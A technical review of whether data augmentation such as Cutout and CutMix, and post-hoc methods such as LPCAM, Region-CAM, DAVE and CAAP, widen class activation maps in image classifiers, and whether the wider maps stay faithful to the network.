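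| Augmentation | mIoU with the bird | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 86.4% |
| Dropping, at random | 45.8% | 86.7% |
| Dropping, guided by attention | 59.1% | 87.4% |
| Cropping, at random | 40.0% | 86.8% |
| Cropping, guided by attention | 58.7% | 87.8% |
| Both, guided by attention | 62.0% | 88.4% |

Guided dropping improved the mIoU by 13.3 points over random dropping, but accuracy by only 0.7. This fits with DeVries and Taylor's finding, since they judged their guided version by accuracy. Guiding the erasure may strongly affect where the maps fall but have little effect on accuracy.

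Cropping can widen a map even though it shows the network less of the bird. A crop around the head hides the wings and tail, and a crop around the wing hides the head, so the network has to classify the bird from different parts in different copies, much as it does with dropping.

The mIoU figures come from an average of all the attention maps, which can cover more of the bird if the maps move to different parts, even if no single map widens. The average also leaves out the classifier's weights, so a map over the tail counts fully even if the classifier hardly uses the tail. The rise from 38.4% to 62.0% strongly suggests that attention fitted the bird better, but it doesn't measure evidence coverage.

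### Filling the gap with another image

Erasing wastes part of every training image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, fill the gap with the same area of a second image and mix the labels to match:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The value of $\lambda$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rectangle has $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ of the image's width and height. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the rectangle has half the width and half the height, so it covers a quarter of the image. A briard picture with a piece of a poodle picture pasted into that rectangle is labeled 75% briard and 25% poodle. The label depends only on area, so it is the same even if the pasted piece shows only the lawn around the poodle.

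CutMix was compared with Cutout and Mixup, an older method that blends two whole images into one. All four networks in the table are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

| Training | Classification accuracy | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 46.3% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 45.8% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 46.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 47.3% |

Yun and colleagues report a larger localisation gain, 5.4 points, on the CUB bird dataset. They also show class activation maps for an image that combines a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle. After training with CutMix, the maps for the two breeds marked the right dogs, while the maps after Mixup were muddled. After Cutout, the map for the Saint Bernard included its belly.

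The one-point gain on ImageNet is small and may come from better classification. Some localisation scores count an image as correct only if the network also classifies it correctly. If this score does, 60.7% of correctly classified images also had a correct box with ordinary training, compared with 60.2% with CutMix. CutMix would then have improved the network's classification but not how well its maps locate objects.

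### A theory of which features a network learns

The explanations so far have been informal, but *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) proves what a very simple network learns with ordinary training, with Cutout and with CutMix.

In their model, an image consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and has the label $y=1$ or $y=-1$. Exactly one patch contains a feature that reveals the label. Each label has several possible features, which are orthogonal unit vectors, and feature $k$ occurs in a share $\rho_k$ of that label's images. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. Among pictures of cats, for example, faces might be common and tails rare.

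The other patches contain noise unrelated to the label. One of them has strong random noise, called dominant noise, plus a faint copy of a common feature from one of the two labels, chosen at random. The rest have weaker background noise.

The network has two trainable weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_{-1}$:

$$f(X)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big[\phi\big(\langle w_1,x^{(p)}\rangle\big)-\phi\big(\langle w_{-1},x^{(p)}\rangle\big)\Big].$$

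Here $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the inner product, which measures how well a patch matches a weight vector, and $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them. The network predicts label 1 if $f(X)$ is positive. Since the output is a sum over patches, each patch's contribution can be computed exactly, as it can for the cells of a class activation map.

Cutout sets a fixed number of random patches to zero, always fewer than half. CutMix replaces a random number of patches with those in the same positions in another image. It then weights the loss for each image's label by that image's share of the patches.

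#### Why ordinary training misses rare features

Early in training, the network's response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of images that contain it. Its response to the noise in one particular patch grows in proportion to the squared length of that noise vector, which is about $\sigma^2d$ for noise of strength $\sigma$. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and noise strengths so that the speeds have this order, from fastest to slowest:

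$$\text{common features}\gg\text{dominant noise}\gg\text{rare features}\gg\text{background noise}\gg\text{extremely rare features}.$$

In ordinary training, the network learns the common features first. Images with rarer features still have a high loss, which the network lowers fastest by memorising the dominant noise in each one. The loss is then small on every training image, so the rarer features get almost no further training. Learning stalls in the same way when a dog's head alone is enough to make the loss small.

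Cutout removes the dominant noise patch from some copies of each image. On those copies, the network learns rare features faster than it memorises the background noise. But it learns extremely rare features more slowly than it memorises that noise, and Cutout can't remove all the background patches at once, so the network memorises the background noise instead of learning those features.

The three theorems give the resulting accuracy on new images. Let $r$ be the total frequency of the rare features and $e$ that of the extremely rare ones. The last column uses $r=0.15$ and $e=0.05$ as an example.

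| Training | Features learned | Accuracy on new images | With $r=0.15$, $e=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | common | $1-\tfrac12(r+e)$ | 90% |
| Cutout | common and rare | $1-\tfrac12e$ | 97.5% |
| CutMix | all | 1 | 100% |

These values hold with high probability, up to an error that becomes negligible as $d$ grows. All three networks classify every original training image correctly. The factor of one half arises because a network that hasn't learned an image's feature can only guess. The results for ordinary training and Cutout hold from some step until the end of a very long training run, so training longer within that run doesn't help. For CutMix, the result is only that the network reaches this accuracy at some step.

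#### Why CutMix spreads the credit evenly

Under CutMix, a patch's contribution can rise and then fall during training, so a comparison of speeds isn't enough. Oh and Yun instead rewrite the loss as a convex function of the patch contributions, which lets them find its lowest point. There, for every training image with label $s$ and every patch $x^{(p)}$ in it,

$$\phi\big(\langle w_s,x^{(p)}\rangle\big)-\phi\big(\langle w_{-s},x^{(p)}\rangle\big)=C_s.$$

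Every patch in training images with the same label contributes the same amount $C_s$, whether the patch contains a common feature, an extremely rare one or only noise.

An invented example with three-patch images shows why an even spread lowers the loss. In network A, the feature patch contributes 6 towards the correct label and the two noise patches contribute 0. In network B, each patch contributes 2. Both networks give 6 on a complete image, so ordinary training does not favor either.

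Now CutMix pastes one patch of a positive image into a negative one, and the label becomes one third positive. Network B always outputs $2-4=-2$, which favours the negative label, and its loss is 0.79. Network A's output depends on which patch is pasted. If the pasted patch has the positive feature and covers the negative one, the output is +6 even though the label is two thirds negative, and the loss is 4.0. Averaged over all possible feature positions, network A's loss is 1.64, about twice network B's.

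If a photograph of a briard on a lawn behaved like one of these training images, its exact map would be flat, with as much credit on each patch of grass as on each patch of dog. The map would cover the whole dog and be entirely faithful to the network, but it wouldn't outline the dog.

New images should behave differently because their noise is nearly orthogonal to the noise the network memorised. Their noise patches therefore contribute little, and most of the credit returns to the single feature patch. The theory thus predicts that CutMix makes a network use the right patch in more images, not that it widens the map of a new image. This may not hold for real lawns, because grass in a new photograph resembles grass in the training set and could keep its credit.

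Oh and Yun make no claim about attribution maps. Their network has only two neurons, and each image has exactly one feature, so no image can show a dog's head and coat as two separate pieces of evidence.

#### Tests of the theory

In a simulation, Oh and Yun trained the network on 300 images of three patches each, with feature frequencies of 0.8 (common), 0.15 (rare) and 0.05 (rarest). With ordinary training, the network learned only the common features. With Cutout, it also learned the rare ones, and with CutMix, it learned all three kinds almost equally well. The pattern was the same with ten neurons for each label instead of one.

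They note that these settings don't exactly match the assumptions of the proofs. The settings also don't produce the order of speeds that the proofs assume. By the rule above, each common feature has a speed of about 120 (the number of images containing it), each rare feature about 23 and each extremely rare one about 8. The squared length is about 125 for the dominant noise and 45 for the background noise. Background noise was therefore faster than the rare features, but the model trained with Cutout still learned the rare features. The simulation supports the theory's conclusions better than it supports the explanation of why Cutout works.

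They also tested CIFAR-10, using published regularity scores, which are lower for images that are harder to classify. They trained ResNet-18s on a tenth of the data and averaged the scores of the remaining images that each network got wrong. The average was 0.687 for ordinary training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. They take this as a sign that the two augmentations teach harder features. But any improvement that corrects the easier mistakes first would also lower the average, so the result is weak evidence of which features the networks learned.

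#### When an image contains two features

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case closer to the briard. Each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. Most images contain both, but a small share contain mainly one.

With ordinary training, a three-layer network provably learns one feature of each class well and the other hardly at all. Which one it learns depends largely on the random starting weights. If an augmentation sometimes removes one feature from an image, the network learns both. On test images that contain only one of the features, the network gets nearly half wrong after ordinary training but classifies almost all correctly after training with removal.

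In this setting, a faithful map widens from the head alone to the head and coat. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-50 with modern augmentation had more sufficient sets than a network with older training, although the two networks also differed slightly in design.

Li and colleagues also find that blending images, as Mixup does, strengthens the network's response to the features it learns and makes it more resistant to noise, but doesn't make it learn the second feature. CutMix removes part of one image and mixes in part of another, so it has both benefits. These findings match the ImageNet localisation scores above, where Mixup scored below ordinary training and Cutout and CutMix scored above it, although the differences were small.

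The proof assumes that the augmentation can remove one feature and leave the other, but it doesn't calculate how often a random square would do so. The experiments measure only accuracy. On CIFAR-100, for example, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network rose from 63.7% to 66.9% with Cutout and to 71.5% with CutMix. The paper uses Grad-CAM maps of aeroplanes to support its assumption of two features, so they can't also test its conclusions.

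### When the map spreads into the background

Erasing can remove too much. If the hidden area covers the whole briard and the label is still "briard", the model can lower the loss on that copy only by using the lawn. Hu and colleagues raise this problem for Cutout and Hide-and-Seek, which may hide all of a small object or only background. Erasing guided by a map avoids hiding only background, but it could remove the whole object more often, especially if it runs for several rounds or the map already covers most of the dog.

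Singh and Lee's results suggest that random hiding has to be extreme before it hides enough whole objects to affect localization on ImageNet. When they raised the probability of hiding a patch from 50% to 75%, the share of correct boxes barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.3%. At 75%, an object that fills four patches disappears completely in about a third of the copies, compared with one in 16 at 50%. However, most ImageNet photographs have a large main subject, and a smaller one would disappear more often.

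MinMaxCAM addresses the spread directly, with one loss that widens the map and another that narrows it. Let $f_i^o$ be the network's features for image $i$, and $f_i$ its features after each pixel has been multiplied by its score in the class activation map. For $S$ images of the same class, the two losses are

$$\text{FRR}=\frac1S\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^o\rVert^2,\qquad \text{CRR}=\frac1{S(S-1)}\sum_{i,j}\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2.$$

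Full region regularisation (FRR) is small when the map keeps everything that affects the features. Common region regularisation (CRR) is small when the masked images of one class have similar features, which favours removing backgrounds that differ between them, such as lawns and beaches. A map that marked the entire image would make FRR zero, and a blank map would make CRR zero, so the size of the final map depends on how much weight each loss gets.

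Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the choice of network rather than to erasing. On the CUB bird dataset, about half of the boxes from MobileNetV2, a small network, were more than 10% background, compared with about a quarter for VGG16. VGG16 gained more from the widening loss, and MobileNetV2 from the narrowing one. With both losses, the share of correct boxes rose from 71.1% to 83.9% for VGG16 and from 65.3% to 75.8% for MobileNetV2.

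The narrowing loss fails when the background doesn't vary. The brown creeper, a small bird, nearly always appears on a tree trunk, so its pictures have the trunk in common as well as the bird.

MinMaxCAM maps should also be interpreted with care as explanations, because the final classifier's weights are trained partly to give the maps a desired shape. Training alternates between ordinary classification and the two map losses, which adjust only those weights. The map still adds up to that classifier's score. For a combined test of localisation and classification, however, Wang and colleagues took the class from a separate ResNet-50, whose answer a MinMaxCAM map doesn't explain.

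Baker, Emigh and Brockmeier (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence*, keep the mask off the background in another way. Their network cuts an object out of one image, pastes it onto the background of another, and is trained to make the results resemble real images. A mask that kept the whole image would easily achieve this, because the result would be the original photograph. They therefore sort the backgrounds into groups and always paste the object onto a background from a different group. If the mask includes some of the original background, the result no longer resembles real images from the new group.

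This network produces masks and doesn't explain a classifier, so its results aren't evidence about faithfulness. It also relies on objects and backgrounds being independent. Baker and colleagues consider that reasonable for man-made objects in sonar images but less so for ordinary photographs, where the creeper and its tree trunk, for example, aren't independent.

### Did localisation really improve?

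Many of the reported gains depend on a fixed cut-off. Singh and Lee, for instance, used 20% of the map's peak for AlexNet and 30% for GoogLeNet, values they chose after looking at a few training images. Choe and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that a fixed cut-off can disadvantage some methods because the best cut-off depends on the network and the data.

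They repeated the comparisons with the best cut-off for each method and chose the models using a separate set of annotated images. Wang and colleagues reprint the results as percentage-point differences from a plain CAM. The ImageNet and CUB scores are the share of correct boxes, averaged over IoU thresholds of 30%, 50% and 70%. The score for OpenImages, another photo collection, compares the map with the object's outline pixel by pixel over all cut-offs. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues' own experiments.

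| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, VGG16 | CUB, ResNet-50 | OpenImages, VGG16 | OpenImages, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +1.7 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −2.6 | −1.4 | −6.3 | +3.5 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| ADL | −0.2 | 0 | +2.6 | −4.6 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| CutMix | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| MinMaxCAM | +2.2 | +2.0 | +6.5 | +4.3 | +1.9 | +2.9 |

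The four erasing and mixing methods beat the plain CAM in seven of their 24 comparisons and did worse in 15. Many of the differences are under a point and may be noise, but the results show no general improvement. CutMix did slightly worse than the plain CAM in every case but one.

Some gains depend on how much overlap the test requires. When the test requires only an IoU of 50%, Hide-and-Seek is about five points better than the plain CAM on CUB with both VGG16 and ResNet-50. Under the same rule, CutMix is 0.8 points better with VGG16 and 5.4 points worse with ResNet-50, compared with a gain of 5.4 points in the CutMix paper.

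MinMaxCAM is the only method in the table that improved on the plain CAM throughout. Its designers ran those tests themselves, but they used the same measures and also tuned it on annotated images. WS-DAN, which isn't in the table, raised mIoU by more than 20 points. That may be more than a change of cut-off could explain, but only a test with tuned cut-offs could show that.

These results weaken the claim that erasing and mixing improve localisation, but they don't show that the networks still use the same small part of the object. For example, if a map has two head cells that score 10 and fifteen body cells that score 1.2, and augmentation raises each body cell to 6, the body's share of the class score rises from 47% to 82%. With a cut-off at 15% of the peak, only the new map includes the body, but with a cut-off at 10%, both maps do, so a comparison with tuned cut-offs could show no difference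 between the two networks. Detecting the change would require hiding the body and measuring how far each network's logit falls.

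## Can a map be widened without retraining the model?

A wider map of an unchanged model is better only if the added area contains regions the model was already using. Suppose the old map marks a briard's head and the new one also marks its coat. If the model was using the coat, hiding it in the photograph should lower the briard logit more than hiding an equally large patch of lawn.

The head alone may be enough for the network, so the comparison has to be repeated with the head already hidden. Let $B$ be the area marked by the old map, $D$ the added area and $f$ the logit. The two drops to measure are

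$$f(I)-f(I\setminus D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(I\setminus B)-f\big(I\setminus(B\cup D)\big).$$

For example, suppose hiding the dog's coat lowers the logit only from 12 to 11.8, but lowers it from 5 to 1 when the head is already hidden. The coat is then backup evidence, and a map that includes it is more complete. If neither drop is larger than the drop from hiding lawn, adding the coat was probably a mistake, even if the new map fits the dog well.

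### Averaging over altered copies

A simple way to change a map is to compute it for several altered copies of the photograph and average the results:

$$\bar M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^{-1}\big(M(\tau_i(I))\big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is an alteration such as a flip, and $\tau_i^{-1}$ moves the resulting map back into place. If the maps contain independent errors, averaging 50 of them reduces the typical error to about 14% of its original size. Averaging does not reduce errors that are the same in every copy.

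Without the inverse transform $\tau_i^{-1}$, the averaged map would be wider only because the individual maps are misaligned. If the dog's head is in column 3 of a 14-column map, flipping the photograph horizontally moves it to column 12. A plain average of the two maps marks both columns equally, so half of the marked area is lawn. Similarly, rotating the photograph by 20 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 35 pixels, or about two patches.

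Even a correctly aligned average can blur the map. Suppose a network uses a single pixel, and its map marks the whole 16-pixel-wide patch that contains it. Shifting the photograph by a few pixels changes where the pixel falls within a patch, so each realigned map marks a slightly different strip around it. Averaged over all 16 horizontal shifts, the scores form a triangle that peaks at the right pixel, which locates it more accurately than a single map does. But with a cut-off at 15% of the peak, the marked strip grows from 16 to 27 pixels, so its edges are less accurate.

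Researchers who make object outlines from class activation maps often average the maps over several image sizes as well as flips. In an enlarged photograph, each cell of the last layer draws on a smaller part of the dog, so a cell over the coat may respond less to the head. The average can therefore include parts that were weak in the original-size map, but it can also include parts that the network uses only when the dog is larger, and those would fail the test above.

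SmoothGrad (2017) averages gradients over copies of an image with random noise added. Wróbel and colleagues show that averaging over Gaussian noise amounts to a convolution, the operation used to blur an image. This convolution runs over nearby images rather than nearby pixels. If a pixel's gradient is 4 in the original photograph and about 1 in most noisy copies, the average is close to 1. That is useful if the 4 was an accident, but misleading if the network really depended on that pixel.

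*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2024) combines occlusion with the kinds of augmentation used in training. It summarises the feature vectors of the augmented copies as a low-dimensional subspace, and compares the subspaces obtained with and without a region hidden. Hiding regions is a real intervention, unlike averaging gradients. But hiding a region can change the features a lot without changing the logit for "briard", so a high score on this measure isn't enough to pass the test.

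DAVE, the method of Wróbel and colleagues, discards the unstable part of the transformer's gradient and averages the rest over altered copies. For each of 50 copies, it:

1. flips the photograph half of the time, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and height;
2. adds noise and computes the remaining part of the gradient;
3. moves the result back into place.

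It then averages the 50 results, which suppresses the patch-grid pattern, and multiplies the average by the original pixel values.

The 20-degree limit was chosen because the networks' output probabilities changed little within it. But a network's probability can stay stable while the evidence it uses changes. A network that can use either the head or the tail could rely on the head in some copies and the tail in others. The average would then mark both. This helps find evidence the network could use but doesn't need, but it doesn't describe the original photograph alone. The noise can also be strong. At its maximum, a copy combines the original image at a weight of 0.5 with noise at a weight of 0.87.

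The localisation test used a two-by-two grid of four photographs, each of a different class, and measured what share of the positive score for each class fell on the photograph of that class. Guessing would give 25%. In the table, input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient without any averaging.

| Network | Input × gradient | SmoothGrad | Best other method | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
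| ViT-B/16 | 32.7% | 34.3% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 30.3% | 30.2% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 30.0% | 31.5% | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 33.3% | 33.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

SmoothGrad scores within two points of input × gradient on all four networks, so adding noise and averaging did little to improve localization here. The best methods after DAVE are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which score much higher than SmoothGrad even though they don't average over copies of the input. DAVE's lead over them must come from some combination of its steps, but the scores don't separate the effect of each step.

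The grid is a better test of faithfulness than overlap with an object, because the other three photographs should contain little evidence for the class. But it can't show whether a map has missed the briard's coat. On single photographs, DAVE put a larger share of its score inside the object's box than any other method did on three of the four networks. On the fourth, ViT-B/16, it put 78.6% there, compared with 80.8% for the best method.

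Wróbel and colleagues also deleted pixels from least to most important. On ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, the class probability fell more slowly with DAVE's order than with the other methods' orders. The test is relevant to missing evidence because a map that wrongly gives the coat a low score would have it deleted early. This result is the best sign that DAVE's low-scoring regions are dispensable, but they didn't delete the most important pixels first or test the regions that averaging had added. They describe DAVE's maps as sharper, rather than wider, than earlier ones.

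### Giving more credit to weak features

The last feature maps of a convolutional classifier can contain information about parts of an object that the classifier gives little weight to. Chen and Sun use this information in LPCAM, which replaces the classifier's weights with examples of object parts that they call local prototypes.

To find the prototypes for "sheep", LPCAM computes ordinary class activation maps for the training images of sheep. On PASCAL VOC, it treats cells that score at least 10% of a map's peak as sheep and the rest as background. It then uses K-means to group the feature vectors of each set into 12 clusters, whose centres might correspond to a head, a leg or grass. LPCAM keeps a sheep centre as a prototype only if the classifier assigns "sheep" a probability above 0.9 from that centre alone. It keeps a background centre only if this probability is below a separate limit.

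For a new image, LPCAM compares the feature vector $f(x,y)$ at each position with the $K_1$ object prototypes $F_i$ and the $K_2$ background prototypes $B_j$:

$$A(x,y)=\frac1{K_1}\sum_i\cos\big(f(x,y),F_i\big)-\frac1{K_2}\sum_j\cos\big(f(x,y),B_j\big).$$

One method scores each part of the image by cosine similarity, sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the peak. Because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, a weakly active leg can score as highly as a strongly active head. In Chen and Sun's invented bird example, the tail's score rises from 27% of the head's to 83%.

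The table gives their results for class activation maps and LPCAM. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies on the object. The results without background prototypes use only the first term of the formula.

| Dataset and map | mIoU | Precision | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, CAM | 48.8% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| VOC, LPCAM without background prototypes | 52.1% | 61.3% | 76.6% |
| VOC, LPCAM | 54.9% | 64.9% | 77.2% |
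| COCO, CAM | 33.1% | 43.8% | 64.6% |
| COCO, LPCAM without background prototypes | 33.9% | 42.2% | 68.5% |
| COCO, LPCAM | 35.4% | 47.1% | 64.7% |

On VOC, LPCAM covered 12 percentage points more of the object with almost no loss of precision. On COCO, it gained precision but hardly any coverage. The wider maps also included railway tracks beside trains and keyboards beside monitors, because these pairs often appear together.

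All these figures measure overlap with objects, and Chen and Sun didn't test faithfulness. The 0.9 rule provides some connection to the classifier. With VOC's 20 classes, a prototype's score for its class must be about 5.1 higher than its scores for the other classes, if those are equal, to reach a probability of 0.9. The legs in LPCAM's map therefore resemble something the classifier would recognise as a sheep.

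But that doesn't make the legs as important as the head in a particular photograph. In Chen and Sun's network, ordinary CAM scores are the cells' contributions to the logit, so 27% is the right ratio for the tail in the bird example. A map that puts the tail at 83% outlines the bird better but explains the network's answer less accurately.

Region-CAM, the method of Cai and Abhayaratne, combines gradients from several layers. At each position of layer $l$, it adds up the positive gradients of the class score $y^c$ over all the feature maps $F_k^l$:

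$$S_l^c(x,y)=\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_k^l(x,y)}\right).$$

The method adds the results from the different layers. It then uses K-means to divide the image into ten groups of positions with similar features, and gives every position in a group the group's average score. It repeats this step from a deep layer to the shallowest one, whose groups follow the object's edges more closely.

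Averaging scores within groups of positions can greatly enlarge the marked area. If two positions in a group score 10 and eight score 1, a cut-off at 15% of the map's peak keeps only the two. Averaging gives all ten a score of 2.8 and leaves the total at 28. If 2.8 is now the map's peak, all ten pass any cut-off set as a percentage of the peak.

Cai and Abhayaratne assume that positions in the same group have the same meaning and should have the same score. In a network with average pooling and a linear classifier, positions with identical last-layer features contribute equally to the logit, so averaging their contributions changes nothing. Averaging changes the map only where the assumption is less certain, which is when the features differ or when the map is computed at an earlier layer and the rest of the network may respond differently to similar features.

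A positive gradient means that strengthening a feature would raise the class score. This can be true even where the feature is absent, so gradients don't measure contributions either.

In the next table, the VOC and COCO columns give the mIoU at each method's best cut-off. The fourth column averages the VOC mIoU over cut-offs from 0 to 1. The last column, which uses a different network (VGG16), gives the share of ImageNet photographs with both the right class and a correct box. LayerCAM is an earlier method that combines maps from several layers.

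| Map | VOC training | COCO validation | VOC, all cut-offs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.5% | 20.2% | 26.8% | – |
| LayerCAM | 54.0% | 31.4% | 26.6% | 47.2% |
| Region-CAM before group averaging | 54.1% | 32.4% | – | 43.1% |
| Region-CAM | 60.1% | 36.4% | 38.4% | 51.7% |

Region-CAM leads both at the best cut-off and on average, so a better choice of cut-off can't explain its gain. Averaging within groups contributes about six of its 13.6 points over CAM on VOC. On ImageNet, Region-CAM does worse than LayerCAM without that step and better with it.

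Cai and Abhayaratne ran one test of faithfulness, in which they hid every part of the image that scored above 85% of the map's peak and classified the image again. VGG16's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.2% with Region-CAM, 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 68.5% with LayerCAM. They conclude that Region-CAM finds the most important regions more accurately.

However, the Region-CAM paper doesn't report matching the size of the hidden areas across methods. Group averaging gives large areas the same score, so Region-CAM may simply have hidden more of each image than LayerCAM, which the paper says leaves only a few points with high scores. The test also hid only the highest-scoring area, so it provides little evidence about the weaker regions that a wider map adds.

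### Copying a patch's representation into a blank image

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) presents CAAP, a method that intervenes inside a vision transformer. It measures how strongly the network predicts "briard" when given the internal representation of only one small part of the photograph.

CAAP runs the network once on the photograph and once on a blank white image, and stores the patch tokens' activations from every layer. To score a patch, it copies the photograph's activations for the three-by-three block of patches around it into the blank run, for the first two thirds of the layers. The class token gathers information from this mixture of copied and blank tokens, and in the remaining layers the network updates the copied tokens as usual. The patch's score is the network's final probability for "briard". A separate class token for each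 patch lets the network compute all the scores in parallel.

CAAP handles redundancy better than hiding one part at a time does, because copying either of two sufficient parts gives a high score. But if the network needs both parts together, copying them one at a time could give both a score near zero.

The three-by-three block also widens the map. If one patch contains all the evidence, it belongs to the blocks of nine patches, so all nine can score highly. Izadi and colleagues use the block because a single copied token often carried too little information, and single tokens gave the worst results in their tests.

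The evaluation compared CAAP with ten other methods on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives CAAP's score followed by the best score among the other methods. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion and for the share of maps whose peak falls on the object.

| Network | Deletion | Insertion | Peak on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.7 / 48.6 | 73.4 / 71.8 | 73.4% / 53.1% |
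| CLIP-L/14 | 34.4 / 44.3 | 75.9 / 75.8 | 74.2% / 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.1 / 49.2 | 80.1 / 78.0 | 41.4% / 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.6 / 31.8 | 64.8 / 69.5 | 82.8% / 70.3% |

CAAP had clearly better deletion scores on three networks. On DeiT3, it scored about the same as Grad-CAM, and four other methods had better insertion scores. On DINOv2, its peak fell on the object slightly less often than the peaks of two other methods, but the difference is within the reported uncertainty.

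Results on other image collections also included exceptions. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, CAAP had the best deletion score but a lower insertion score than RISE (30.7 against 34.8). On Food-101 it had the best insertion score, but two methods had better deletion scores. Izadi and colleagues also compared settings, such as how many layers to copy, on the same images they used for the main results. This may favour CAAP a little, although they report that the exact number of layers made little difference.

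CAAP's maps were the most concentrated on every network except CLIP, where Grad-CAM's were more concentrated, as measured by the Gini index, which is high when a few patches hold most of the score. CAAP's maps still matched the objects' outlines better than the other maps did over the full range of cut-offs on all four networks. A map can therefore fit the object better without spreading its score more evenly.

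Pasting a block's pixels onto a blank image, instead of copying its activations as CAAP does, produced maps with a deletion score of 55.6 on ViT-L/16, against 42.7 for CAAP. The activations apparently contain useful information that the network can't get from the block's pixels alone.

Some of the information in a patch's activations comes from other patches. Izadi and colleagues chose to copy activations from the middle layers because patches of the same object have exchanged information by then but have mixed less with the background. A coat token may therefore score highly because it contains information from the head. The network could then recognise a briard from that token, as CAAP's score indicates, but hiding the coat's pixels might still have little effect. Covering the head in the photograph before copying the coat's activations would help to show whether the score depends on the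 coat itself or on information from the head.

### How much of the missing area was already in the model?

For convolutional networks, LPCAM gives the most direct estimate of how much a map can be widened without retraining. On VOC, CAM missed 34.8% of the object area, and LPCAM missed 22.8% with the same trained network and nearly the same precision. LPCAM therefore recovered about a third of the missing area from features the network already had. On COCO, the full method recovered almost none of the missing area, and a version without the background prototypes recovered about a tenth with somewhat lower precision.

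These are estimates of what the features contain, and the classifier may use less. In Chen and Sun's network, summing the original CAM scores over the area that LPCAM adds would show how much of the logit that area supplies. A share of 40% would mean that the original map's cut-off had excluded evidence the classifier uses, while 2% would mean that LPCAM had mostly added parts of the sheep that the classifier barely uses. Region-CAM's figures can't answer this question, because nearly half of its gain on VOC comes from spreading scores over similar positions.

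CAAP offers better evidence that the network uses the highlighted patches, since its deletion scores depend on the network's output. On three of the four transformers, some influential patches must have ranked too low in the other maps. But CAAP's concentrated maps don't suggest that those patches usually covered the rest of the object. Its tie with Grad-CAM on DeiT3 also suggests that in some networks few influential patches remained to be found.

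## Does widening by augmentation make maps less faithful?

Some mixing augmentations lower the scores of a network's maps on a faithfulness test. At least one doesn't, and part of the drop may come from changes in the network rather than errors in the maps. The main evidence is *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* by Won, Bae and Kim (2023, revised June 2025). There is little comparable work, and *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) describes a lack of research into how augmentation changes the patterns that networks learn.

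### Wider maps, with more of the heat off the object

Won and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both with ordinary training and with five mixing methods, including Mixup, CutMix, RecursiveMix and PixMix. RecursiveMix shrinks an already mixed image from the previous training step and pastes it into the next one, while PixMix blends photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures. They made maps of each network with five attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals when passing gradients back through the network).

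On 2,000 ImageNet validation images, the networks trained with mixing had wider maps, but much of the added heat fell outside the object. The average pointing score, the share of a map's heat that lies on the object, was 0.559 for ordinary training and 0.476 to 0.530 for the mixing methods.

This makes the map less precise, but not necessarily less faithful. If training with CutMix led the network to use the lawn around a briard, as Oh and Yun's theory allows, a map that highlights the lawn would be faithful. Testing this requires deleting parts of the image and comparing the results across networks, which is harder than comparing two maps of the same network.

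### Inter-Model Deletion

Suppose an ordinary network and a CutMix-trained network both get maps that rank the pixels at random. As the test removes pixels in that order, the ordinary network's probability for "dog" soon falls, and the area under its probability curve is 0.2. The CutMix network was trained on many images with missing pieces, so its probability falls more slowly and the area is 0.4. If the test removes the least relevant pixels first, a larger area counts as better, so the CutMix network's map appears twice as faithful.

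Won and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call Inter-Model Deletion:

$$\text{IMD}=\text{AUC}_{\text{least relevant first}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random order}}.$$

Both worthless maps now score zero. A map scores well only if its order preserves the network's output for longer than a random order does.

On CIFAR-10, the average score across the attribution methods was 27.53 for ordinary training, 15.69 for CutMix (43% lower) and 12.15 for Mixup (56% lower). The differences were much smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary training scored 52.13, CutMix 46.16 (11% lower) and RecursiveMix 52.63. The network and image size also differed between the two datasets, so we can't tell from these figures why mixing lowered the score so much more on CIFAR-10.

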